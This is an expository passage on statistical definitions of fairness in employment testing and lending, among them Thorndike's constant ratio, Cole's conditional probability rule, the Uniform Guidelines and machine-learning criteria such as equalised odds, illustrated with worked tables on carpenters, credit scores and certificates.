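Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, argued that the usual method tends to miss differences in slope and exaggerate differences in intercept. They simulated nearly 16 billion samples, varying factors such as sample size, the reliability of the measures and the gap between the groups' scores. In one set of realistic conditions, with 300 or 400 people per sample, they built in a slope difference and an intercept difference that each explained 1% of the variation in performance. The standard tests detected the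 intercept difference 88% of the time and the slope difference 9% of the time. Most real studies are smaller, with a typical sample of about 70 to 110 people according to reviews of validity research.

Even a very large sample may give a study little chance of detecting a difference in slope. A 1999 GATB study by Rotundo and Sackett covered 17,020 white and 1,212 black workers and found no difference in slope. The correlations were .15 for white workers and .10 for black workers. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had a 10% chance of detecting a difference of that size. To reach 80%, it would have needed 90,000 white and 32,000 black workers and much more reliable ratings. In a second comparison, with 6,296 black workers, the correlations were .15 and .14, and the chance of detecting the difference was 5%, no higher than the false-positive rate.

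Those calculations show that the GATB study could not rule out small differences in slope. They are weak evidence that it missed a large one, which would have been much easier to detect. Aguinis and colleagues reply that small differences can affect many people. They estimate that using one line for everyone would wrongly reject about 250 of the 1,212 black workers in the first comparison and wrongly accept about 1,134 of the 6,296 in the second. The estimated errors are in opposite directions because the lines are so flat. With a slope of .15, a vertical gap of only 0.06 standard deviations between two lines shifts the test cutoff by 0.4, so tiny changes in the data can reverse which group the test appears to favour.

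The second part of the challenge is that measurement error alone can produce overprediction. Any test score is partly luck. A high score from a member of a low-scoring group is more likely to owe something to luck than the same score from a member of a high-scoring group, so the member of the low-scoring group will on average perform less well. The data will then show different regression lines for the two groups even if true ability predicts performance identically in both. Aguinis and colleagues calculated how often this would happen with a test reliability of .80, a validity of .50, a gap of one standard deviation between the groups and a minority share of 20%. Researchers would report a difference in intercept 12% of the time with 250 people and 46% of the time with 1,500, instead of the intended 5%.

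This is a good reason not to infer that the lower-scoring group's ability translates less well into performance. But it doesn't help employers much, because they have only the imperfect scores, and at a given score the overprediction is real. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, addressed the statistical objection and concluded that cognitive tests still overpredict African Americans' job performance.

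The evidence for Hispanic workers is less settled. In 2020 Berry and colleagues combined average figures for the three quantities in the formula above (the test gap, the performance gap and validity) and found that tests underpredicted Hispanic performance by 0.21 standard deviations. Berry then reanalyzed the question with Sackett and Zhang in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2023). They found overprediction instead, by 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations depending on how they corrected for flaws in the data. The two analyses differed in their samples, in how they adjusted for the narrower range of scores among people already hired, and in whether they took validity from all workers or from the majority alone.

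## Thorndike's constant ratio: selection in proportion to success

A test can meet Cleary's standard and still show a larger gap between two groups in scores than there is in their performance. In "Concepts of Culture-Fairness" (1971), Robert Thorndike argued that this is unfair to the lower-scoring group, which loses places that its performance would have earned. He did not think the groups had to share a regression line, and was willing to use a different cutoff for each. He argued that researchers should concentrate on "fair use of the test scores, rather than on the scores themselves" (quoted in Hutchinson and Mitchell).

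### Why a weak test widens the gap

Suppose one regression line fits both groups, so that the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. Overprediction is then zero, and the formula for it reduces to a simple relation between the gap in average performance and the gap in average test scores:

d_Y = r × d_X

If a test has a validity of 0.3, a group that scores one standard deviation lower on it performs only 0.3 standard deviations lower on the job. The two gaps would be equal only if the test predicted job performance perfectly.

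Suppose an employer selects everyone who scores above the higher-scoring group's average, and counts as successful anyone who would perform above that group's average. If scores follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the impact ratio is again 0.32, whatever the test's validity. The success rate is 50% in the higher-scoring group, but in the other group it depends on the test's validity.

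| Validity | Gap in performance | Lower-scoring group's success rate | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | 1.0 | 16% | 0.32 |
| **.5** | 0.5 | 31% | 0.62 |
| **.3** | 0.3 | 38% | 0.76 |
| **.1** | 0.1 | 46% | 0.92 |

At a validity of .3, about the average for the GATB, members of the lower-scoring group are three-quarters as likely to be good at the job as members of the other group, but only a third as likely to get it.

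The shortfall arises even though the scores in this example are accurate, because the employer has to turn chances into yes-or-no decisions. Ten applicants who each have a 40% chance of success will include about four good workers, and those four count towards their group's success rate. If the employer's threshold is higher than 40%, it rejects all ten. A larger share of the lower-scoring group's good workers fall below the threshold, so a single cutoff disadvantages that group more.

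### The rule as an equation

Thorndike's remedy, which Cole quotes, was to set qualifying scores so that applicants qualify "in proportion to the fraction of the two groups reaching a specified level" of performance. As an equation, with A and B for the two groups:

selection rate of A / success rate of A = selection rate of B / success rate of B

Rearranging gives a target for the impact ratio:

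selection rate of A / selection rate of B = success rate of A / success rate of B

Under demographic parity, this target is 1 for every job. Thorndike's target varies with the groups' success rates in the job and equals 1 only when those rates are the same.

Cole illustrates the rule with one group in which 50% would succeed and another in which 80% would. Their selection rates must then be in the proportion 50 to 80, an impact ratio of 0.625. An employer with enough places could select 50% of the first group and 80% of the second. With fewer places, it could select 25% and 40%, or 5% and 8%. The ratio of selection to success would be 1, 0.5 or 0.1, but always the same for both groups, which is why later writers called the rule the constant ratio model.

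In the earlier example with 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 places, one regression line fitted both groups and the validity was .5. Cole counts performance at or above the majority average as success, so about 31 minority applicants and 200 majority applicants would succeed. The minority makes up 13.4% of those who would succeed, so Thorndike's rule gives it 13.4% of the places. Taking the 100 highest scorers would give it four or five places. To reach 13, the employer has to set the minority's cutoff about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the majority's.

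Thorndike's rule is a quota in that it fixes each group's share of the places. Cole distinguishes it from an ordinary quota, which someone sets in advance based on a value judgment about representation. Thorndike's shares come from performance data and change if the data change.

The rule also removes the penalty that the Einhorn–Bass procedure imposes on a group whose performance is hard to predict. If two groups have the same success rate, their selection rates must be equal, however well the test predicts in each. Unlike the Einhorn–Bass procedure, the rule cannot exclude a group completely if some of its members would succeed.

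Thorndike's constant ratio doesn't always favour the lower-scoring group. In the table's second row, the target impact ratio is 0.62. With a cutoff low enough to accept 98% of the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio is 0.86, so the higher-scoring group has too few places for its successes. Few employers are that lenient. In this example, the impact ratio exceeds the target only when the employer accepts more than about 86% of the higher-scoring group. As the employer becomes more selective, the ratio falls further, to the lower-scoring group's disadvantage.

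### The carpenters

The test passed 69 white carpenters for 71 good ones, and 13 black carpenters for 16 good ones.

| | White | Black | Black figure as a share of white |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection rate** | 76% | 29% | 0.38 |
| **Success rate** | 78% | 36% | 0.46 |
| **Selection rate / success rate** | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The test breaks Thorndike's rule, since the black group has fewer passes for each good carpenter, but it comes much closer to meeting that rule than to meeting demographic parity. In the last column, the bottom row is 0.84 and would be 1 under Thorndike's rule, while the top row is 0.38 and would be 1 under demographic parity. With 69 white carpenters passing, Thorndike's rule would require 15 or 16 black carpenters to pass, two or three more than did. The four-fifths rule would require 28, and demographic parity 34.

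Two or three people are too few to support a firm conclusion. A rough significance test of the difference between 0.97 and 0.81 gives a z of about 0.7, compared with 5.3 for the difference in selection rates. If we accept both the supervisors' ratings and Thorndike's rule, most of the gap in pass rates matches a gap in performance, and the rest could be chance.

The result also depends on the pass mark, at which about as many carpenters passed as were good. A stricter mark might well have produced a larger violation, as it would in the bell-curve example, but the table doesn't include the individual scores needed to check this.

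### How many, but not which ones

The carpenters' ratios are close to 1 partly because errors cancel out. Nine poor white carpenters passed and 11 good ones failed, so the number who passed is only two short of the number who were good. In terms of the four outcomes, Hutchinson and Mitchell write the constant ratio as

(TP + FP) / (TP + FN)

A false acceptance adds one to the ratio's numerator, and a false rejection adds one to its denominator. Under this rule, hiring someone who will fail therefore offsets rejecting someone from the same group who would have succeeded, even though the rejected person gains nothing.

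Thorndike's condition can be met even when everyone selected from one group fails. With Cole's success rates of 50% in group A and 80% in group B, and ten applicants in each group, five members of A and eight of B would succeed. An employer with 13 places could select the eight successful members of B and the five members of A who will fail. This meets the condition because the number selected from each group equals the number in that group who would succeed.

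| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful and selected** | 0 | 8 |
| **Unsuccessful and selected** | 5 | 0 |
| **Successful and rejected** | 5 | 0 |
| **Unsuccessful and rejected** | 0 | 2 |
| **Selected / successful** | 5 / 5 = 1 | 8 / 8 = 1 |

The constant ratio is 1 in both groups, so the employer has complied with Thorndike's definition, but it has made every possible mistake about group A and none about group B. Dwork and colleagues found the same weakness in demographic parity, and tying the number of places to performance does not remove it.

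Thorndike wrote of qualifying scores, so the employer would rank the members of each group by test score and select from the top. If the test has any validity in group A, the highest scorers will include a larger proportion of successful people than the group as a whole, and choosing all five failures would be nearly impossible.

I think this reply works for an employer that is using the rule to set cutoffs.

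It works less well for an auditor, who may see only the selection and success rates and can't tell from them how the employer chose within each group. It also depends on the test predicting performance in both groups. If scores in group A were unrelated to performance, ranking by score would select people at random, and only two or three of the five selected would be expected to succeed, compared with all eight from group B.

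Lewis makes a related point about the Federal Aviation Administration, whose trainee air traffic controllers had to pass a course after being hired. The constant ratio does not depend on how strongly the test predicts performance, so an employer can satisfy it while hiring people from the two groups with very different chances of success. If hires from one group fail the course more often, the adverse impact the employer avoided in hiring reappears during training.

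### Fair shares for groups, unequal treatment of individuals

Even when the employer ranks applicants honestly, the rule treats some individuals worse than others with the same score. In Cole's example with 100 places, the last minority applicant accepted has a 53% chance of success, while the employer rejects majority applicants with chances as high as 67%. This is unfair discrimination by Guion's definition. Thorndike recognised the problem and wrote that fairness based on individuals' predicted performance and fairness based on group performance "will always be in conflict".

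The employer loses little in this example, since the expected number of successes among the 100 people selected falls by less than one, from about 76. The dispute is mainly over whether a group can have a claim to places. A defender of the rule can argue that the group lost places because the test is weak, and that the employer chose the test. A critic can argue that individuals, not groups, apply for jobs, and that the rejected applicant with the 67% chance of success did nothing to cause the shortfall.

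The National Academies complicate this defence by pointing out that a weak test wrongly rejects low scorers of every race at a higher rate than high scorers. The lower-scoring group suffers more only because more of its members have low scores. Thorndike's rule compensates that group with a lower cutoff, but a low-scoring member of the other group, who faces the same risk of wrongful rejection, gets no help and may face a higher cutoff than before. Another objection is that matching rejections to failures can give a different result from matching selections to successes.

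In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington compared Thorndike's rule with its rivals by restating them as correlations. Suppose group membership has a correlation of .2 with job performance, and the test has a validity of .5. Cleary's standard then implies a correlation of .4 between group membership and test scores (.2 / .5). Thorndike's rule allows .2, the same as for performance. A third criterion, close to the rule Cole later proposed, allows only .1 (.2 × .5).

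Thorndike's figure is the geometric mean of the other two, so Darlington called it a compromise and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". He also proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test is perfect or performance is unrelated to group membership. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that these translations into correlations are exact only under the assumption of normal distributions.

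### The guidelines' definition of unfairness

An idea much like Thorndike's entered federal policy in 1978. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, a test may unfairly deny opportunities to a group whose members characteristically score lower if the score differences are "not reflected in differences in a measure of job performance". Like Thorndike, the agencies compared the gap between groups in test scores with the gap in job performance, and they did not mention regression lines.

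Requiring that a gap in test scores be "reflected" in performance is close to Thorndike's definition only if the two gaps must be similar in size. Almost every weak test on which groups differ would then fail, including tests that are unbiased by Cleary's definition. If any gap in performance is enough, a test with a gap of one standard deviation passes even when the lower-scoring group performs only slightly worse.

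The guidelines also protect only the group with lower scores, whereas the constant ratio can be too low for either group. They compare averages and set no target for selection rates, so employers do not need to draw a line between success and failure. Thorndike's target depends on that line. If two groups' average performance differs by half a standard deviation, the target ratio of selection rates is 0.62 when success means reaching the higher group's average. It rises to 0.82 if the line is one standard deviation lower and falls to 0.42 if it is one standard deviation higher.

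A few paragraphs later, the guidelines switch to their Cleary-like definition. It conflicts with the stricter reading of the first definition whenever one regression line fits two groups with different averages. An employer that finds unfairness may keep the test if it adjusts how it uses the test to ensure "compatibility between the probability of successful job performance and the probability of being selected". This requirement could describe Guion's principle for individuals or Thorndike's for groups. The agencies called fairness "a developing concept" and generally expected only large employers and test developers to study it.

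The difference between the two definitions matters in the lawsuit *Melendez v. Illinois Bell*. *Junk Science, Test Validity, and the Uniform Guidelines for Personnel Selection Procedures* (Bryant and Siegel, 2010) describes the case from the plaintiff's side. Carmelo Melendez applied in 1988 to be the telephone company's assistant manager of urban affairs and failed its test of verbal and quantitative ability. In 1987–88, 87% of white applicants and 53% of Latino applicants passed, an impact ratio of 0.61.

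One validation study compared the test scores of 147 white and 57 Latino employees with their supervisors' ratings a year later. The Latino employees scored about 0.62 standard deviations lower on the test but only 0.23 lower on overall job performance. The difference was not statistically significant on 12 of the 15 ratings, including overall performance. Bryant and Siegel conclude that the test was unfair under the guidelines. The company's lawyer replied that white employees did score significantly higher on three ratings, and that the guidelines refer to differences in "a measure" of performance. The judge struck this line of questioning.

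Bryant and Siegel are right that an employer shouldn't be able to pick the three ratings that suit it. But with only 57 Latino employees, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that performance was equal, and the Latino employees' average rating was lower on 13 of the 15 scales. The comparison of 0.62 with 0.23 supports Bryant and Siegel's case better, and it shows the pattern that concerned Thorndike.

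Cleary's standard does not support the charge of unfairness. Among white employees, the test had a correlation of only .14 with overall performance, so their regression line predicts a performance gap of about 0.09 standard deviations. The actual gap was 0.23, so the line slightly overpredicted Latino performance, though the difference could easily be chance. Melendez won, and the appeals court upheld the decision in 1996, but it based its reasoning on "strong evidence" that the test could not predict job performance.

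Lewis suggests using Thorndike's rule more directly under the guidelines. When a test fails the four-fifths rule, the employer could check whether a difference in success rates makes up for the difference in selection rates. This would have defined the vague word "reflected" numerically, but the agencies did not adopt a formula.

### Little use in machine learning

Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent to Thorndike's rule in the machine learning literature on fairness. They also found no common name for the ratio of positive predictions to actual positives, although related measures such as precision have well-known names. The closest techniques they list serve other purposes. Class mass normalisation, for example, adjusts a model's predictions so that the overall share in each category matches a known share.

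In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva argued that fair risk scores must satisfy "base rate tracking", which means that the difference between two groups' average scores has to equal the difference between their actual rates of the outcome. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies this criterion to COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and reports significant departures from it.

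Like Thorndike's rule, Eva's criterion of base rate tracking is meant to keep scores from separating groups more than outcomes do, but it applies to average scores, not decisions. If an employer had an accurate probability of success for every applicant, the average probability in each group would equal its success rate, so base rate tracking would hold exactly. If the employer then hired only applicants above a single threshold, it could still take far fewer people from the lower-scoring group than Thorndike's rule requires.

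## Cole's conditional probability: equal chances for those who would succeed

Thorndike's rule sets how many places each group gets but does not ensure that the group's capable members get them. Nancy Cole, a researcher at the American College Testing Program (ACT), argued that someone who could do the job should not have a smaller chance of getting it because of their group.

No employer can select every such applicant, as Cole acknowledged. There may be too few places, and nobody knows for certain in advance who will succeed. But an employer with past records of scores and performance can work out what chance a capable applicant has under a given cutoff. It can then set each group's cutoff so that this chance is the same:

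P(selected | successful, group A) = P(selected | successful, group B)

In terms of the four outcomes, each side of the equation is TP / (TP + FN). If one group's cutoff gives applicants who would succeed an 80% chance of selection, the other group's cutoff must do the same, even if the two cutoffs differ.

Cole first set out the rule in a 1972 ACT research report, calling it the "equal opportunity model". In the 1973 journal article, Cole renamed it the conditional probability model because the rule uses the probability of selection only among people who would succeed.

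Cole saw the rule as a refinement of Thorndike's, and a short formula connects the two:

chance for the successful = (selection rate / success rate) × precision

The part in brackets is Thorndike's ratio. Multiplying it by precision removes the people who are selected and then fail, so a false acceptance no longer offsets a false rejection. The employer in the earlier example met Thorndike's condition by choosing only future failures from group A. That would break Cole's rule, because applicants who would succeed had no chance of selection in group A and a 100% chance in group B.

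### The carpenters, sorted by performance

To apply Cole's rule to the carpenters, we divide the number of good carpenters selected in each group by the number of good carpenters in that group. The table also shows the same calculation for the bad carpenters.

| | White | Black | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good carpenters who passed** | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 0.59 |
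| **Poor carpenters who passed** | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 0.38 |
| **All carpenters who passed** | 69 of 91 (76%) | 13 of 45 (29%) | 0.38 |

The impact ratio is 0.59 among good carpenters, compared with 0.38 among all carpenters. Part of the overall disparity therefore reflects the larger share of black carpenters with poor ratings, but the ratio among good carpenters is still well below four-fifths. A good black carpenter was only slightly more likely to pass than a poor white one.

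The difference between 85% and 50% gives a z of 3.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But there were only 16 good black carpenters, so a few results could change z substantially. If two more of them had passed, z would have been 2.0.

By Thorndike's measure, the figure for black carpenters was 0.84 of the figure for white carpenters, much closer to equality. The two measures differ because the test's precision was 62% for black carpenters and 87% for white ones. Under equal prediction, the lower precision meant the test was too generous to black carpenters, but under Cole's rule it counts against the test, because a smaller share of the black group's passes went to people who could do the job.

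To match the white rate, 13 or 14 of the 16 good black carpenters would have to pass. The number of extra passes this would take depends on how well the scores separate good from poor carpenters below the pass mark. If the scores didn't separate them at all, the employer would in effect be choosing at random from the 32 who failed, a quarter of whom were good, and would have to pass about 22 more. That would bring the total to 35, one more than demographic parity requires. An employer with individual scores could probably match the white rate with fewer passes.

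### Why a weaker test can mean more places

Rearranging the earlier formula gives the selection rate that Cole's rule requires:

selection rate = chance for the successful × success rate / precision

If two groups have the same success rate, the one with lower precision needs the higher selection rate. A smaller share of the people selected from that group succeed, so the employer has to select a larger share of the group to give its successful members the same chance of being selected.

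In the earlier example, half the applicants in each group would succeed, and the test's validity is .5 in the first group and .3 in the second. Suppose the employer keeps the first group's cutoff from Einhorn and Bass's procedure but sets the second group's cutoff by Cole's rule.

| | Better-predicted group | Worse-predicted group |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection rate, Einhorn–Bass** | 18% | 5% |
| **Selection rate, Cole** | 18% | 22% |
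| **Chance for the successful, Einhorn–Bass** | 29% | 7% |
| **Chance for the successful, Cole** | 29% | 29% |
| **Precision, Cole** | 79% | 66% |

If the test did not predict success in the second group, the employer would have to select 29% of that group at random, and half of those selected would fail.

This looks odd to anyone who thinks of a test score as evidence that an applicant has to provide, because the less an employer can learn about the members of a group, the more of them it has to hire. The same result appears in one of Cole's own examples, where the groups have the same average scores and performance but the minority's regression line is flatter. Equal prediction selects very few minority applicants, while Cole's rule selects a larger share of the minority than of the majority.

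The result is harder to defend in the earlier example where the minority's line is both flatter and lower. Cole's rule selects 17% of the minority applicants, although only 15.9% could do the job. If half of the majority applicants would succeed, as in Cole's first two examples, only about a third of the selected minority applicants would succeed.

Cole defends the rule on the grounds that the institution, not the applicants, chose the test. The institution can look for a better predictor or use different predictors for different groups, while a capable applicant can do nothing about a test that fails to detect their ability. Under Cole's rule, poor prediction makes the institution select more people who then fail, which gives it a reason to improve the test.

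Cole also calculated that moving from Einhorn and Bass's procedure to hers would reduce the success rate among everyone selected from 88% to 81% in the first of these examples and from 81% to 75% in the second. She accepted that an institution's interests count for more when it has to invest heavily in each person, but thought they count for less in public bodies and education.

These losses are modest partly because majority applicants fill most of the places. The success rate is 75% overall but much lower among the minority applicants selected, many of whom would give up other opportunities for a job they then lose. Majority applicants also bear some of the losses. In the second example, 17 of the 100 places go to minority applicants instead of majority applicants with better predicted performance. Some of those majority applicants, who also had no say in the choice of test, would have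 succeeded.

Cole's rule can also differ from equal prediction for reasons other than a poor test for one group. In another example, the minority has a steeper regression line than the majority but lower averages. Equal prediction selects two of the 100 minority applicants, and Cole's rule selects ten. The rule can also help a majority. When Cole exchanged the two groups' data, equal prediction was unfair to the majority by her definition.

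### The same equation in machine learning

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. They called this equal opportunity. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the condition is identical to Cole's, although the 2016 paper cites none of the testing research of the 1970s.

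Unlike demographic parity, equality of opportunity always allows an error-free predictor, because such a predictor selects every successful person in every group.

Hardt and colleagues also defined a stricter condition, equalised odds, which adds a second equation to Cole's:

P(selected | unsuccessful, group A) = P(selected | unsuccessful, group B)

Equality of opportunity doesn't limit how many unsuccessful people an employer selects, so an employer could hire every capable member of two groups and every incapable member of only one. Equalised odds rules this out. The carpenters' test violates both equations, since 45% of the white carpenters who were poor at the job passed, compared with 17% of the black carpenters who were.

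The psychologists Petersen and Novick considered this pair of conditions in 1976 but did not recommend it, because they thought both could hold only if the groups had equal success rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that this was a mistake, since an error-free test meets both conditions whatever the success rates are.

#### Setting the cutoffs

To achieve equality of opportunity, Hardt and colleagues keep the original model and choose a cutoff for each group. They pick a target, such as an 80% chance of selection for people who would succeed, and find the cutoff in each group that produces it. They then add up the losses from the resulting errors and repeat the process with other targets to find the one with the lowest total. Cole had used a similar search, with printed tables of the normal distribution, but looked for the pair of cutoffs that would fill a fixed number of places.

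Equalised odds is harder to achieve because a group's single cutoff determines the chances of selection both for those who would succeed and for those who would not. Usually no pair of useful cutoffs, one for each group, makes both chances match across groups. Hardt and colleagues solve this with a lottery. A group can have two cutoffs, where everyone above the upper one is selected, everyone below the lower one is rejected, and people in between are selected with a fixed probability.

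The carpenters' table has only pass and fail, but a lottery can still equalise the odds. The employer could select a random 69% of the white carpenters who passed, all the black carpenters who passed, and a random 17% of the black carpenters who failed. On average, this would select 58% of the good carpenters and 31% of the poor ones in each group. It equalises the chances of good carpenters mostly by lowering the white carpenters' chance from 85% to 58%, and partly by raising the black carpenters' chance from 50% to 58%.

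If equality of opportunity were the only requirement, the employer could keep the white results as they are and select 22 of the 32 black carpenters who failed. Good carpenters in both groups would then have an 85% chance of being selected. But the employer would also select about 74% of the black carpenters who are bad at the job, compared with 45% of the white carpenters who are.

#### What each rule costs a lender

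Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for Asian, white, Hispanic and black people. They counted someone as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | What is the same in every group | Share of maximum profit |
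|---|---|---|
| **Maximum profit** | Chance of default at the cutoff | 100% |
| **Race-blind** | Score at the cutoff | 99.3% |
| **Equality of opportunity** | Chance of a loan for non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| **Equalised odds** | Chance of a loan for non-defaulters, and for defaulters | 80.2% |
| **Demographic parity** | Share of people who get a loan | 69.8% |

The maximum-profit rule is Einhorn and Bass's single risk threshold. Under both this rule and the race-blind rule, black people who would not default found it much harder to get a loan than other non-defaulters did. Demographic parity made it easier for them than for other non-defaulters. Equality of opportunity removed the disadvantage and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did.

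Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equality of opportunity because the scores were most accurate for white people. The lender had to give up that extra accuracy and treat every group like the worst-predicted one. As a result, non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

The percentages depend on the assumed 82% threshold. They apply only roughly to hiring, because a lender can correct an unfair cutoff by making more loans, while an employer with a fixed number of vacancies has to reject one applicant to hire another.

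#### A rule for selection or a warning sign

Hardt and colleagues make Cole's argument about who should bear the consequences of a poor test. They say their method moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker. A company that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group. Under equality of opportunity, failing to learn this reduces its profit. Equalised odds gives the company a stronger incentive to assess the group well, because poor prediction in even a small group makes decisions worse for everyone.

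Cole wanted colleges and employers to adopt the rule widely for choosing people, whereas Hardt and colleagues present theirs mainly as a way to find possible problems that need investigation. They advise adjusting cutoffs only when a company can no longer improve its data or its model, and warn that neither meeting nor violating the condition settles whether a system is fair.

Hardt and colleagues support this warning with two imaginary scores. One combines a person's financial record with a stand-in for race, such as the languages spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment but differs on average between races. Only the first looks like racial profiling, but in the case they constructed, both scores have exactly the same statistical relationship to race and repayment, so both violate equalised odds to the same degree. No calculation based only on group, score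 and outcome can tell them apart, so someone has to judge whether the information that went into the score was legitimate.

### Not all successful people are equally good

Cole's rule requires a line between success and failure. Cole recognised that institutions also care how well people perform, but thought a simple division suited institutions that graduate or retain everyone who reaches a minimum standard. The division creates a problem for fairness, because it puts people who would barely cope in the same group as people who would excel.

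Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, illustrate this with two groups of people who are all able enough to be selected. In the first group, 80% are at a lower level of ability and 20% at a higher one. In the second, the proportions are reversed. In both groups, the test wrongly rejects 16% of people at the lower level and 2% at the higher level. It therefore rejects about 13% of the first group and 5% of the second.

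This test treats equally able people identically but still violates Cole's rule. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes when the subgroups are combined. An employer that lowered the first group's cutoff to satisfy Cole's rule would give people in that group a better chance than equally able people in the second group.

Borsboom and colleagues consider two groups whose abilities follow bell curves with the same spread but different averages. They prove that if a test treats equally able people alike, suitable members of the group with the lower average always have a smaller chance of selection than suitable members of the other group. In simulations with averages one standard deviation apart, the difference in chances was between 5 and 10 percentage points, and it stayed about the same over a wide range of test reliability.

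A stricter standard requires equal chances of selection at each exact level of performance. The National Academies used this standard in 1989 when they called selection "performance fair" if people at a given level of job performance have the same distribution of test scores in every group. They added that selecting by score would then take the same proportion of good workers from each group. Borsboom and colleagues' argument implies that this result follows only if "good" means one exact level. Equalised odds can express the stricter standard because Hardt and colleagues defined it for outcomes with any number of levels.

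To find how far a test departs from this standard, one can run the regression backwards and predict test scores from performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Thorndike mentioned this second line almost in passing. If both groups have the same spread and validity, the gap in test scores between equally good performers is

score gap at equal performance = d_X – r × d_Y

where d_X and d_Y are again the gaps in average test scores and average performance. If one ordinary regression line fits both groups, d_Y equals r × d_X, and the formula becomes (1 – r²) × d_X. With a validity of .3 and test averages one standard deviation apart, members of the lower-scoring group score 0.91 standard deviations below members of the other group who perform equally well. Adding 0.91 to their scores removes the difference at every level of performance.

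The difference between Cole's rule and this one depends mainly on the gap in performance between the groups. Suppose the employer selects the top 20% of the higher-scoring group, and success means performing at or above that group's average. Without an adjustment, the employer selects 27% of the successful people in the higher-scoring group and 6% of those in the other. After the 0.91 adjustment, the figures are 27% and 26%. The remaining one-point difference arises because "success" covers a range of performance levels, and it is small because the groups' average performance differs by only 0.3 standard deviations.

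The carpenters' ratings differed much more. If their performance followed bell curves with the same spread, a test with a validity of .5 that treated equally good carpenters alike would still produce a gap of about six points between good white and good black carpenters. The actual gap was 35 points, so differences within the "good" category probably explain only a small part of it. Comparing carpenters with the same exact rating would test this directly, but dividing the 16 good black carpenters by rating would leave only a handful at each level.

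## Conditional statistical parity: equal rates among people alike in legitimate respects

Conditional statistical parity requires every group to have the same selection rate among applicants who are alike in the respects that may legitimately count, such as holding a licence or a degree. An employer can observe these facts when it hires. Cole's rule instead compares applicants who would succeed, and the employer can't identify those people at that point.

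Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, gave the standard definition while studying algorithms that help judges decide whom to detain before trial. In their example, judges would detain black and white defendants at equal rates if they had the same number of prior convictions. For hiring, the definition becomes

P(selected | L = l, group A) = P(selected | L = l, group B), for every l

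where L is the chosen set of legitimate factors and l is one combination of their values, such as "has the certificate and five years' experience".

Leaving group membership out of a model is not enough to meet this condition. A model without data on applicants' sex could still score taller people higher among those with the same certificate, and would then select more men. A test for conditional statistical parity would reveal this, provided that height is not one of the legitimate factors.

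### A certificate that accounts for the whole gap

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. Eighty of the men and 40 of the women hold a certificate. The employer hires half of the certificate holders and a tenth of the others.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With certificate** | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 1.00 |
| **Without certificate** | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 1.00 |
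| **All applicants** | 42 of 100 (42%) | 26 of 100 (26%) | 0.62 |

The overall impact ratio is well below four-fifths, and the gap is statistically significant (z is 2.4). Yet men and women with the same certificate status have exactly the same chance. The gap of 16 percentage points comes from multiplying two differences. Holding the certificate raises the chance of selection by 40 points, and men are 40 points more likely to hold it:

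0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

The employer could reach demographic parity by also hiring 42 women, for example 32 of the 40 with certificates and ten of the 60 without. A woman with a certificate would then have an 80% chance of a job, against 50% for a man with one. Whenever groups differ in a factor that affects hiring, an employer cannot have equal rates both overall and within each category.

Whether the original gap is acceptable depends on whether the job needs the certificate. In one version of the job, the certificate is irrelevant, and 40% of applicants would do the job well whether or not they hold it. In another version, 50% of holders would do it well but only 10% of the others. In both, the employer picks at random within each category.

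| | Irrelevant certificate: men | Irrelevant certificate: women | Relevant certificate: men | Relevant certificate: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate** | 40% | 40% | 42% | 26% |
| **Selection rate** | 42% | 26% | 42% | 26% |
| **Selection rate / success rate** | 1.05 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Chance for the successful** | 42% | 26% | 48% | 41% |

If the certificate is irrelevant, men and women are equally able, but a capable woman has a much smaller chance of being selected than a capable man. Thorndike and Cole would both object. If the certificate is relevant, each group's selection rate equals its success rate, so Thorndike's rule holds exactly. Cole's rule comes closer to holding, with a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.62.

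Conditional statistical parity holds in both versions because the employer makes the same decisions in both. The equation doesn't include what the certificate is worth, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

Cole's rule still fails slightly when the certificate is relevant, because some people can do the job without it. They make up six of the 26 capable women but only two of the 42 capable men, and the employer hires few people without a certificate. A factor can therefore help predict performance and still leave one group's capable members less likely to be hired.

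### How much of a gap can a factor explain?

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, had already proposed dividing a gap into a part that a legitimate factor explains and a remainder that they called "bad" discrimination:

total gap = explainable gap + bad gap

They objected to methods that trained models to produce equal rates overall. They argued that if a legitimate factor explained part of the gap, such methods would overcorrect and discriminate against the other group.

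They illustrate the division with an imaginary university that receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Most of the women apply to medicine and most of the men to computer science, which is easier to enter.

| | Medicine | Computer science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women admitted** | 15% of 800 | 35% of 200 | 19% |
| **Men admitted** | 25% of 200 | 45% of 800 | 41% |

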